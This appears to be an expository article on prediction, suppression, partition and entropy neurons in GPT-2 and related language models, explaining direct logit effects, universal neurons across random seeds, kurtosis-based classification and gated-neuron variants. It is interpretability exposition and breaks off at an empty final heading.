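# Prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 language models

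## How one neuron changes the next-token prediction

Language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A prediction neuron raises the model's scores for a small, coherent set of possible next tokens, such as the numbers that name years, and leaves most other scores nearly unchanged. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a set. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) described both kinds of neuron in copies of GPT-2 that differ only in their random starting weights. GPT-2 is a series of models that OpenAI released in 2019. The models are small by present standards and are often studied in mechanistic interpretability, which uses a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out what it computes.

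Most neurons in a GPT-2 model act on other neurons, and their role is hard to describe. Prediction and suppression neurons are mainly in the later layers, close to the output, so we can learn a good deal about what each one does from a short calculation on its weights.

### From tokens to logits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Many tokens include the space in front of a word, so " an" with a leading space and "an" without one are separate tokens. For any stretch of text, the model outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next.

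The model first converts each input token into a vector, which in GPT-2 medium is a list of 1,024 numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector that the layers update at each token position. GPT-2 medium has 24 layers, each with two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the feed-forward part, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), then works on each position separately. Both parts change the stream only by adding their output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and all the outputs added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this sum.

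After the last layer the model normalises the vector (it subtracts the mean of the entries and divides by their standard deviation) and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, W_U. This matrix gives one raw score per token, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(token) = exp(z_token) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

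### The anatomy of a neuron

Each MLP layer of GPT-2 medium contains 4,096 neurons. A neuron has an input vector w_in, a bias b (a single number) and an output weight w_out, which is a vector as long as the residual stream. If x is the normalised residual stream that reaches the layer, then

activation = GELU(w_in · x + b)

contribution to the residual stream = activation × w_out

The dot product w_in · x is large when x points in the direction the neuron responds to. GELU multiplies its input by the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below that input. Large positive values pass through almost unchanged, large negative ones come out close to zero, and no input gives a result below about −0.17. Training fixes the direction of w_out, so the input text affects only how much of it the neuron adds.

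Since the stream is a sum and W_U acts linearly, the neuron's share of the logits separates out:

W_U (x + activation × w_out) = W_U x + activation × W_U w_out

This line omits the final normalisation, and x is the rest of the final residual stream. The product W_U w_out is the neuron's direct logit effect. It contains one number for each of the 50,257 tokens, and you can compute it from the weights without running the model.

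Suppose that a neuron has a direct logit effect of 0.75 on every token that names a year and almost zero on every other token. If w_in · x + b is 2.04 on some text, the activation is about 2 and the neuron adds 1.5 to the logit of each year token. The odds of any year token against any other token, such as "1970" against " the", then grow by a factor of exp(1.5), or about 4.5. The odds of "1970" against "1971" do not change, so the neuron affects how likely a year is to come next but not which year it would be.

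The change in probability depends on its starting value. The table shows the combined probability of all year tokens before the neuron acts, after a push of +1.5, and after a push of −1.5 from a suppression neuron.

| Before | After +1.5 | After −1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.3% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 33% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 82% | 18% |
| 90% | 98% | 67% |

Raising the logits of the year tokens has the same effect on the prediction as lowering all the other logits by the same amount, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Gurnee and colleagues choose between the two descriptions by convention, shifting W_U so that each neuron's effects on the logits average to zero over the vocabulary. A neuron then counts as raising a few tokens if its effects on them are far above zero and its effects on most other tokens are close to zero.

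Because GELU never goes far below zero, a GPT-2 neuron's activation is either clearly positive or close to zero, so the signs in W_U w_out show which tokens the neuron raises and which it lowers. This does not hold for every newer model. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) study Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, whose gated MLP layers compute each activation by multiplying σ(w_gate · x) by w_in · x, where x is read from the residual stream. The second factor can be negative, and then the neuron lowers the tokens that its output weight favours. They still interpret neurons by projecting the weights onto the vocabulary, but they find that most neurons mix several concepts, which need to be separated first.

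The direct logit effect is an estimate because it leaves out what happens between the neuron and the output. Elhage and colleagues write that information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it, and they saw hints of deletion by some neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input vectors. Later layers can also use what a neuron has written and add effects of their own. Both errors shrink towards the end of the network and are zero for a neuron in the last layer.

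The final normalisation still rescales every contribution, however, so W_U w_out gives the relative sizes of the changes in the logits and not their exact values. Occasionally a neuron acts mainly through this rescaling, an effect that W_U w_out misses. In one GPT-2 medium model, Gurnee and colleagues found a last-layer neuron with an unusually large output weight and the flattest direct logit effect of any neuron in the model. When they fixed its activation at higher values, the ranking of tokens hardly changed but the probabilities spread out, because the large output increased the standard deviation by which the model divides.

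### Reading the network through its vocabulary

Passing internal vectors through the unembedding goes back to a blog post by nostalgebraist (2020), *interpreting GPT*. The post applied the final decoding step to the residual stream at intermediate layers of GPT-2's largest version, as if the network had stopped there. This technique, called the logit lens, gave sensible results surprisingly often. Early layers tended to give nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and the guesses then moved closer to the final answer layer by layer. For example, in a sentence about GPT-3 that broke off at "an aut", the middle layers predicted "oreceptor" before the later layers predicted "oregressive".

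nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what the activations contain. It also assumes that a direction means the same thing at every depth, which is a poor assumption for early layers. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced a corrected version, the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change at a given layer typically alters the final output and recovers meaningful content from layers where the plain lens fails. For late neurons the plain version is on firmer ground, and W_U w_out is simply the logit lens applied to one neuron's output weight.

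In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to single neurons. They split each MLP layer's output into one contribution per neuron and showed that each contribution multiplies a token's unnormalised probability by an exponential factor, as in the year example. To test whether people could interpret the projections, they had graduate students look at the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each of 120 randomly chosen neurons in the smallest GPT-2. The students could fit 37% of those tokens into a recognisable concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. One neuron gave high scores to drinks such as coffee, tea and soda, and another to relative pronouns.

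They then asked whether layers move a token to the top of the ranking by raising its score or by lowering the scores of competing tokens. They ran 2,000 examples through a 24-layer GPT-2 and selected the ten neurons with the largest contributions at each layer. They compared two kinds of event: an MLP layer moving the model's final prediction into first place, where it stayed, and the top-ranked token losing first place. The averages were as follows.

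| Token | Highest push from the ten neurons | Mean push | Lowest push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises to first place and stays | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| Drops from first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |

A token that drops gets a mean push of about zero, so it seems to lose its place because others overtake it. Geva and colleagues concluded that MLP layers work by promoting tokens. An intervention gave results consistent with this. They picked ten neurons whose top tokens were words like "safe" and "thank", and held their activations at 3 on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though the text became somewhat less fluent. Forcing neurons on shows that their direct logit effects are real, but it is weaker evidence of how the model uses them without intervention.

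The evidence for promotion was incomplete, though. In the same data, some of the dominant neurons in the last two layers strongly suppressed the leading candidate. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme cases to small clusters of neurons, 1.7% of the total, that favour either rare tokens or very common ones, and suggested that these neurons handle easy predictions. They also annotated only the top of each neuron's token list, so they would have found no concept in a neuron that mainly suppresses open parentheses, because its related tokens are at the bottom.

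### The " an" neuron

Miller and Neo (2023) studied a single prediction neuron in *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*. They wanted to know how the model chooses between "a" and "an" before the noun appears. They had difficulty finding a prompt on which the model firmly predicts " an". In the one they chose, the narrator picks a pear from a pear tree, then climbs an apple tree, and the text ends with "and picked". GPT-2 Large gave " an" a probability of 64%. They used the logit lens to track the difference between the logits of " an" and " a" through the network and found that it jumped after the MLP in layer 31.

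To test whether that layer caused the prediction, they used activation patching. They replaced "apple" with "lemon", which switches the prediction to " a", and reran the lemon text with one component's activation copied from the apple run. They measured the share of the original logit gap that each swap restored. Copying the whole layer-31 MLP restored 49%. Copying only neuron 892 of that layer restored 50%, so the layer's other neurons did not help overall.

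This is strong evidence, but only about one pair of sentences, so Miller and Neo also ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. The relation was noisy, and other neurons with a similar output weight may explain some of the noise.

The patching score alone does not show whether a neuron promotes " an" or suppresses " a", since either would close the same gap. To find out, Miller and Neo took the dot product of the neuron's output weight with each token's vector, which is the same quantity as the direct logit effect. The values for " an" and variants such as " An" and "An" were far higher than the rest. They then searched for other neurons using the weights alone. A neuron that they first matched with " though" also favoured " however", an early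 sign that such neurons are better described by a class of tokens than by a single token. They noted that a large dot product need not mean a large effect, since later layers may cancel the neuron's contribution or attention may supply the same prediction.

### Three kinds of direct effect

Gurnee and colleagues applied the same projection to neurons throughout GPT-2 medium and examined the full distribution of each neuron's effects over the vocabulary. Among the neurons that recur across the separately trained copies, they found three patterns, which can be detected automatically using simple statistics of that distribution.

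The direct effect of a prediction neuron is to raise the logits of a small set of related tokens and leave most others nearly unchanged. One published example raises the logits of the integers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years in ordinary text.

A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a small set of related tokens and leaves most other logits nearly unchanged. The example neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. When it fires, those tokens become less likely, and the odds of most other tokens relative to one another barely change.

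A partition neuron raises the logits of one large part of the vocabulary and lowers those of nearly all the rest. The example neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of tokens that do not. In English text, a leading space usually marks a new word, so this neuron in effect shifts the odds between starting a new word and continuing the current one.

Gurnee and colleagues amended the earlier claim about promotion to account for suppression neurons. In their version, late MLP layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing concepts in the vocabulary. This change does not affect the evidence from earlier layers, and it gives a more ordinary explanation for the strong negative pushes that Geva and colleagues had seen in the last two layers. Prediction and suppression neurons can act on the same tokens. In GPT-2 medium, one neuron suppresses the integers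 from 1700 to 2050, which the example prediction neuron promotes.

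## Finding the neurons from weights and across random seeds

A neuron that appears in separately trained models is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, so Gurnee and colleagues chose which neurons to study by matching them across copies of GPT-2 according to when they fire. They then used the weights to work out how the matched neurons affect the logits. Finally, they computed the same weight statistics for every neuron in all five medium-sized copies.

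### The models

The copies came from Stanford CRFM (2021), a research centre at Stanford University, which made them so that the effects of randomness in training would be easier to study. It trained five GPT-2 small and five GPT-2 medium models, each from a different random seed, for 400,000 steps on OpenWebText, an open collection of web text. Gurnee and colleagues label the copies a to e, as in GPT2-medium-a. The copies were trained separately from OpenAI's models, so a neuron in GPT2-medium-a has no relation to the neuron with the same number in OpenAI's GPT-2 medium.

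Gurnee and colleagues assume that a new random seed is the smallest change one can make to a model. If few neurons recur across seeds, even fewer should recur between models that differ in size or data.

Five seeds is a small sample. Van der Wal et al. (2025) have since released PolyPythias, which adds nine seeds for each of five sizes of Pythia, another family of open models.

### Matching neurons by when they fire

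Gurnee and colleagues ran the copies on 100 million tokens from the test set of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. For neuron i in model a and neuron j in another copy, they calculated the Pearson correlation between the two activations:

ρ(i, j) = E[(v_i − μ_i)(v_j − μ_j)] / (σ_i σ_j)

Here v_i is the activation of neuron i, and μ_i and σ_i are its mean and standard deviation over the tokens. The correlation is 1 if the two activations always rise and fall in proportion, and about 0 if they are unrelated. GPT2-medium has 98,304 neurons, so each pair of models gives about 9.7 billion correlations. Storing the activations of two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so the researchers kept only running totals, which are enough to calculate the correlations at the end.

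For each neuron in model a, they then took the highest correlation with any neuron in the other model. This number is hard to interpret on its own. Two models trained on the same text carry much of the same information, so a neuron may correlate fairly well with some neuron in the other model even if it has no real counterpart there.

They therefore built a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the other model by a random Gaussian matrix, which replaces every neuron with a random mixture of all the neurons in its layer. The mixtures carry roughly the same information as the neurons, but no single mixture is a unit of the network. The excess correlation of neuron i is how much better its best match among real neurons is than its best match among mixtures, averaged over the other four models:

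excess(i) = average over b, c, d, e of [max ρ(i, neuron) − max ρ(i, mixture)]

Suppose a neuron's best match has a correlation of 0.8 in every other copy and the best mixture reaches 0.25. The excess correlation is 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, so this one would count as universal. They ran the same search on GPT2-small and Pythia-160M.

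| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium-a | 98,304 | 1,253 (1.27%) |
| GPT2-small-a | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | 1.26% |

(For GPT2-medium-a the paper prints 1.23%, slightly less than its own count implies.)

A neuron with a good match in one copy usually had a good match in the others. For universal neurons in GPT2-medium-a, the best correlation in the closest copy was on average only 0.105 higher than in the most distant one. The high share of universal neurons in GPT2-small is harder to explain. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have proportionally fewer universal neurons, but they leave the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT2-small but a lower share of universal neurons. The two models differ in training text and in several details of design and training.

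The cut-off of 0.5 is a convention, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, and the number of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search on the five small models with 5 million tokens, at three points in training. After 300,000 steps, 11.33% of neurons passed a cut-off of 0.4, 5.71% passed 0.5 and 2.41% passed 0.6. Universal neurons were fairly stable during training. More than 80% of those found at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and consistently more than 90% in the last two layers.

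Gurnee and colleagues expected universal neurons to be easier to interpret than others. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, and two training runs are unlikely to combine the same unrelated concepts in one neuron. A neuron with a single important function is more likely to recur. Consistent with this, universal neurons are usually off and occasionally fire strongly, whereas the input to a typical non-universal neuron has a roughly Gaussian distribution.

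### From weights to token classes

Matching neurons by activation shows that a neuron recurs across seeds, but not how it affects the prediction. To measure this, Gurnee and colleagues used the neuron's direct logit effect, W_U w_out, computed after standard preprocessing of the weights.

GPT-2's normalisation steps also multiply each entry of the normalised vector by a learned number γ and add another learned number b. Both operations are linear, so the next matrix and its bias can absorb them. W_in becomes W_in diag(γ), and the neuron's bias becomes b_in + W_in b. The scale of the final normalisation goes into W_U in the same way. The researchers then subtract from each w_out the mean of its entries, because every later normalisation would remove that mean anyway. They also centre W_U by subtracting the average token vector. The software library they used, TransformerLens, has functions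 for both kinds of centring in its *HookedTransformer*.

They then compute either W_U w_out or the cosine between w_out and each token's vector in W_U. The cosine ignores vector length, so it is better for comparing neurons whose output weights differ in size.

To find out which tokens a neuron affects, they wrote several hundred automated tests. Each test gives every token a yes-or-no label, such as whether it contains a digit or consists of capital letters. The score for a neuron and a label is the reduction in variance:

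1 − [(1 − β) σ²(no) + β σ²(yes)] / σ²(all)

Here β is the share of tokens with the label "yes", and the three σ² terms are the variances of the neuron's effects on the "no" tokens, the "yes" tokens and the whole vocabulary. The score is close to 1 if the label accounts for nearly all the variation in the neuron's effects across tokens, and close to 0 if it accounts for none. Regression trees use the same quantity to decide where to split their data.

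### Sorting neurons by the shape of their effects

The automated tests can find only classes that someone has thought of. The shape of the distribution of effects gives a way to sort neurons without naming the class first. If X is the effect on a randomly chosen token, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

skew = E[((X − μ)/σ)³]

kurtosis = E[((X − μ)/σ)⁴]

Cubing keeps the sign, so skew is positive if the long tail is on the right and negative if it is on the left. The fourth power gives great weight to extreme values, so kurtosis is high if a few tokens have effects far from all the others. A Gaussian distribution has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. Avrahamy and colleagues subtract 3 to give a Gaussian a kurtosis of 0, so their kurtosis figures are 3 lower than those used here.

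Suppose a neuron's effects on the vocabulary are Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except that 8 is added to the effects on 1% of the tokens, or about 500. The variance rises to 1 + 0.01 × 0.99 × 8² = 1.63. The third moment about the mean is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 8³ = 4.97, and dividing it by 1.63^1.5 gives a skew of about 2.4. The fourth moment is about 46, and dividing it by 1.63² gives a kurtosis of about 17. The table compares this neuron with three others. The last column gives the score of a test whose label picks out exactly the right tokens.

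| Effects on the vocabulary | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 1 | 0 | 3 | none |
| 1% of tokens moved by +8 (prediction) | 1.63 | 2.4 | 17 | 39% |
| 1% of tokens moved by −8 (suppression) | 1.63 | −2.4 | 17 | 39% |
| Half moved by +2, half by −2 (partition) | 5 | 0 | 1.7 | 80% |

In the prediction case, the 500 shifted tokens account for about 93% of the fourth moment, which is why kurtosis picks out such neurons so well. Shifting the same tokens down instead of up changes only the sign of the skew. The partition neuron has no extreme tokens, so its kurtosis is below that of plain noise, and it stands out by its variance instead. Its skew is zero only because the two groups are the same size.

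Kurtosis also depends on the size of the class. If the neuron moves a single token by +8, the kurtosis is 3.1, and if it moves 10% of the vocabulary by +8, the kurtosis is 6.7. Gurnee and colleagues include only neurons with a kurtosis above 10 when they compare the skews of late neurons, which would exclude both of these. A neuron that affects one token would need to move it by about 25 standard deviations to be included. Selecting by kurtosis therefore favours neurons that act on medium-sized classes, such as years, and can miss a neuron that acts on one or two words. Later work has also used kurtosis. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), for instance, uses it to choose example neurons in the larger model OLMo-7B.

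### Two meanings of "across seeds"

Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all the universal neurons in the later layers of GPT2-medium-a are prediction, suppression or partition neurons. A universal neuron has close counterparts that fire on the same inputs in the other copies of the model, which were trained from different random seeds. Only about 1% of all neurons are universal, so this finding doesn't show that most prediction neurons are.

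They also computed the variance, skew and kurtosis for all neurons in all five medium models and compared the totals layer by layer. The models had very similar numbers of each type of neuron at each depth. This comparison doesn't match individual neurons, so it would hold even if no neuron in one model had a counterpart in another. It is good evidence that training reliably produces these types, but it can't show that the year neurons in one model fire on the same text as those in another. Nobody inspected all the neurons counted, so some with high kurtosis may affect tokens that have nothing obvious in common.

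### What the direct logit effect leaves out

The labels come from weights alone, so they don't depend on the text the model reads. A neuron with a very clear direct logit effect may hardly ever fire, or may fire mostly when the prediction is already settled, so activations are needed to measure how much it matters in practice.

The labels also leave out the effects mentioned earlier that neurons have through later layers. Looped models, which pass their activity through the same block of layers several times, are an extreme case. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts prediction and suppression neurons in several looped models and notes that the counts cannot change from one pass to the next. In the looped model Ouro, the repeated block contains some of these neurons, so on every pass but the last their output goes back into the block's first layers.

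A more general problem is that models pack many features into few dimensions. Weights can then contain interference, meaning connections that are by-products of the packing, according to an article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability papers. W_U fits 50,257 tokens into 1,024 dimensions, so some tokens may appear on a neuron's list because of interference.

The final normalisation is a further source of error, which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They replaced the standard deviation in each normalisation step of GPT-2 models with a fixed number, then fine-tuned the models to work with this change. In the original GPT-2 small, estimates that treated the scale as constant were off by an average of 49% of the true direct effect of attention heads, compared with zero in the altered model. These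 figures are for attention heads, and the error may differ for individual neurons.

### Entropy neurons

Some neurons act almost entirely through the final normalisation. One is L23.945 (neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT2-medium-a, counting layers from 0), the neuron mentioned earlier that spreads out the probabilities while hardly changing their ranking. Gurnee and colleagues found it while looking at neurons with large weights. They looked at these because training penalised large weights in these models, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. L23.945 has the 15th-largest weight norm in the model.

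The neuron makes the residual stream longer in a direction that W_U maps to almost zero. If this raises the stream's standard deviation by half, the normalisation divides every other contribution by 1.5 times as much, so a gap of 3 between the logits of the two leading tokens shrinks to 2. The odds between them fall from about 20:1 to about 7:1, but their order stays the same. Gurnee and colleagues call this an entropy neuron, because entropy measures how spread out a distribution is.

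They also found a neuron one layer earlier, L22.2882, that writes in nearly the opposite direction (the cosine between the two output weights is −0.886). Fixing its activation at higher values lowered the standard deviation and made the predictions more confident. Forcing activations in this way shows what the two neurons can do, but not whether the model uses them like this on ordinary text. In some cases, raising the activation of the entropy neuron even lowered the entropy.

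Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied how entropy neurons act on ordinary text. They selected six neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small that have a large weight norm and a low variance of logit effects. They set each neuron's activation to its average and measured the change in the loss, the prediction error that training minimises. They then repeated this with the scale of the final normalisation held constant, which leaves only the direct effect. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and in some cases only a small fraction of it. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same layer, the two effects did not differ significantly. This suggests that the direct logit effect is a fair guide to most neurons in the last layer, which is reassuring for work on prediction and suppression neurons.

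Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition of W_U to split the residual stream into 768 perpendicular directions, ranked by how strongly W_U scales each one. The scaling drops almost to zero at around the 755th direction, so about a dozen directions have almost no direct effect on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively along these directions.

Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in other model families. The final normalisation accounts for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. One possible reason is dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M, and the one trained with dropout had a more marked set of unread directions. The GPT-2 copies used dropout, but the standard Pythia-160M did not.

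On ordinary text, the strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is especially active when a passage repeats, which is when the model becomes most confident. On repeated sequences of 100 tokens, keeping its activation from rising above its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%. Stolfo and colleagues traced part of this activity to induction heads, attention heads that continue repeated text. When they disabled three of these heads, the neuron's activation fell almost to its level during the sequence's first occurrence.

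The models without normalisation allow a direct test of the mechanism. Baroni and colleagues fixed each of the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 medium at its average activation. This increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the version without normalisation. That version was also overconfident, although Baroni and colleagues think the neurons' lack of effect only partly explains this.

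Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This change does show up in the direct logit effect, but these neurons fit poorly into the three types because their effect is graded over the whole vocabulary, with no clear class of target tokens. One such neuron in Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This brings the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies in its training text, because the model otherwise tends to predict common tokens even more often than they occur.

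## Where the two families occur, in GPT-2 and in other models

Prediction and suppression neurons are scarce in the first half of GPT-2 medium and become common towards the output. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the spread of skew and kurtosis in each of the 24 layers, averaged over the five copies. From about the halfway point, more and more neurons have the high kurtosis and positive skew that mark prediction neurons, until the balance shifts abruptly to suppression neurons at the very end of the network.

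In their January 2024 preprint, Gurnee and colleagues described a shift to "a much larger number of suppression neurons" and called the pattern "remarkably consistent" across seeds. In the June 2024 journal version, they described only a shift "towards suppression neurons" and called the pattern "quite consistent". The milder wording fits the evidence better, because the curves show the distribution of skew and kurtosis in each layer, not how many neurons suppress a coherent class of tokens.

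Both types are scarce in the first half of the model, but early neurons can still influence the prediction through later layers. The direct logit effect doesn't measure that influence.

### Tied embeddings and the token just read

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn input tokens into vectors and to turn the final vector into logits. An output weight that points away from the vector for " 1970" therefore both lowers the logit of " 1970" as the next token and removes the information that " 1970" was the token just read.

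Tied embeddings could have produced the late suppression neurons as a side effect. The residual stream starts as the current token's vector, and the dot product of a vector with itself is large, so using the same vectors for input and output favours a repeat of that token. Words rarely follow themselves, so something in the network has to cancel this bias, and late suppression neurons might do so by removing the input token's vector.

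To rule out such an artefact, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia has separate input and output matrices, so a neuron can erase an input token without systematically lowering that token's logit. The results were largely the same, which is good evidence against the tied-embedding explanation. But the five models differ in size, so comparing them doesn't show how much the pattern varies between Pythia seeds.

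Researchers have found neurons that erase the token just read, but much earlier in the network. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They searched the first half of each network for token detectors, neurons that fire if and only if the current token is one of a small group. To qualify, a neuron had to have at least 95% of its activations come from at most five tokens, and had to fire at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, most of which responded to variants of a single word.

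For more than 80% of the detectors, the output weight points away from the tokens that trigger them. One neuron in layer 5 of the largest model fires on "weather" and its variants. Its output lowers the scores of those tokens and raises the scores of " patterns" and " conditions", which often come next. OPT also ties its embeddings, so we can't tell from the projection whether such a neuron mainly erases the input or mainly prevents a repeat.

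The suppression neurons in GPT-2 are at the other end of the network and lower candidates for the next token, whether or not those tokens have just appeared. Their effects are also more one-sided than those of the "weather" neuron, which raises some tokens about as strongly as it lowers "weather".

When Voita and colleagues describe the layers of OPT as behaving like an ensemble, they mean that the layers divide up the tokens they detect. In the largest model, each layer has detectors for no more than about 1,500 tokens, mostly different ones from layer to layer, and together the layers cover more than 10,000. The ensemble hypothesis for prediction and suppression neurons instead concerns many neurons acting on the same tokens.

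### Counts in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, counted both types in eleven models: OpenAI's four GPT-2 models, four Pythia models and three models from Microsoft's Phi family. They used the same statistics as the earlier study, which shares an author with theirs. Across the eleven models, prediction neurons appear around the midpoint, peak at about 85% of the depth (about layer 20 in a 24-layer model) and then decline. Suppression neurons are densest in the final layers, where they outnumber prediction neurons. These counts support the stronger wording of the preprint.

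The density of these neurons varies between models much more than their position does. Phi models have nearly 15% prediction neurons and 25% suppression neurons per layer, presumably in the densest layers, since both types are scarce in early layers. Lad and colleagues report that Phi's density is 5–8 times that of GPT-2 and 3–7 times that of Pythia, which would give GPT-2 roughly 2–3% prediction neurons and 3–5% suppression neurons. They also write that GPT-2 has more prediction neurons than Pythia. This seems to conflict with their ratios, so it is unclear which of the two has more.

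Lad and colleagues found the high density surprising and noted that Phi models outperform others of similar size, but they didn't test whether the two are connected. The counts depend on the unembedding matrix W_U as well as the neurons' output weights, so an unusual W_U could also raise them.

They then compared the counts with how the prediction changes through the network. They used the logit lens to get a prediction after every layer, and KL divergence to measure how far each one was from the final prediction. The divergence changes little in the first half of the network and starts to fall quickly where prediction neurons become common. Phi-1 has fewer prediction neurons than the other Phi models, and its divergence falls more slowly.

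This fits the idea that prediction neurons help form the prediction, but it is only a correlation, and other components change over the same layers. The match also fails after about 90% of the depth, where prediction neurons become less common but the intermediate prediction keeps approaching the final one, in some Pythia models even faster than before.

### Universal neurons during training

Counting neurons doesn't show how much they matter. Nandan and colleagues ran an ablation experiment on the five GPT-2 small copies, but they selected universal neurons by matching activations and didn't sort them into prediction and suppression neurons. At the 0.5 cut-off, the share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 training steps to 5.71% after 300,000. The growth was most noticeable in the deeper layers.

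After 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 steps, they set the output of all universal neurons to zero and measured the increase in loss and the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions. They did the same with non-universal neurons as a control. Removing the universal neurons, which numbered about 2,100 of 36,864 at 300,000 steps, changed the predictions substantially, while removing the non-universal neurons changed them very little.

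If the control experiment removed every non-universal neuron, it switched off about 94% of the model's MLP neurons, and it is hard to see how the model could still predict well after that. The result would be easier to understand if the control group was smaller, but the comparison would then be less striking.

Nandan and colleagues also ablated neurons one layer at a time, and ablating the universal neurons in the first layer had by far the largest effect. Prediction and suppression neurons are scarce in that layer, and many universal neurons in the first two layers of GPT-2 medium respond to a particular word. The experiment is therefore good evidence that some universal neurons matter, but weak evidence that prediction and suppression neurons do.

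### Gated neurons can do both

GPT-2, Pythia and Phi have ordinary MLP layers, in which all strong activations are positive. In the gated layers of many newer models, as mentioned earlier, activations can also be strongly negative, so the skew of a neuron's direct logit effect no longer shows whether the neuron promotes or suppresses. In SwiGLU, the type of gated layer in Llama and OLMo,

activation = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

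Swish(z) is z × sigmoid(z) and has a curve similar to GELU's. When the gate is open (w_gate · x is large and positive), the sign of w_in · x determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output weight. So the same neuron could promote years in one text and suppress them in another.

The sign of the skew is also partly arbitrary. If you reverse both w_in and w_out, the skew of W_U w_out changes sign, but the neuron behaves exactly as before because the two minus signs cancel.

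Sebastian Gerstner and Hinrich Schütze get round this in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* by estimating the usual sign of the activation from the weights. They calculate

cos(w_in, w_gate) × skew

and label the neuron a prediction neuron if the result is positive and a suppression neuron if it is negative. If w_in and w_gate point in similar directions, w_in · x is usually positive when the gate is open, so the skew has its ordinary meaning. If they point in opposite directions, the meaning is reversed. Reversing both w_in and w_out changes the sign of both factors, so the label stays the same, as it should.

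Gerstner and Schütze applied this rule to OLMo-7B, an open model with 352,256 neurons. They found 1,319 prediction neurons and 410 suppression neurons, together about 0.5% of the total. Both types are mostly in the final layers, as in GPT-2. This finding about depth holds even if the signs are wrong, because the combined count depends only on kurtosis.

The total of 0.5% can't be compared with the shares in Phi or GPT-2, because it depends on an unusually high kurtosis threshold. Gerstner and Schütze first classed the 1,000 neurons with the highest variance as partition neurons. They then set the threshold high enough to keep the other two types from overlapping with this group. It was about 234 on the scale used here, compared with 10 in the analysis of late GPT-2 neurons.

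To see how strict this is, suppose that a neuron raises a share p of the vocabulary by equal amounts and leaves all other tokens exactly unchanged. Its kurtosis is then

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 3

This exceeds 234 only if p is below about 0.42%, which is roughly 210 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000. Such a cut-off favours neurons that act on one word and its variants, and can exclude those that act evenly on a larger class.

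Gerstner and Schütze call their estimate of the sign "not very trustworthy". In the twelve gated models they studied, the cosine between w_gate and w_in is close to zero for most neurons, so its sign is weak evidence. For example, they chose neuron 29.4180 (neuron 4180 in layer 29) as the clearest of the suppression neurons, but its cosine is only −0.03. In a sample of 20 million tokens, its strongest activation was positive and promoted "there" after "here or".

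### The "again" neuron

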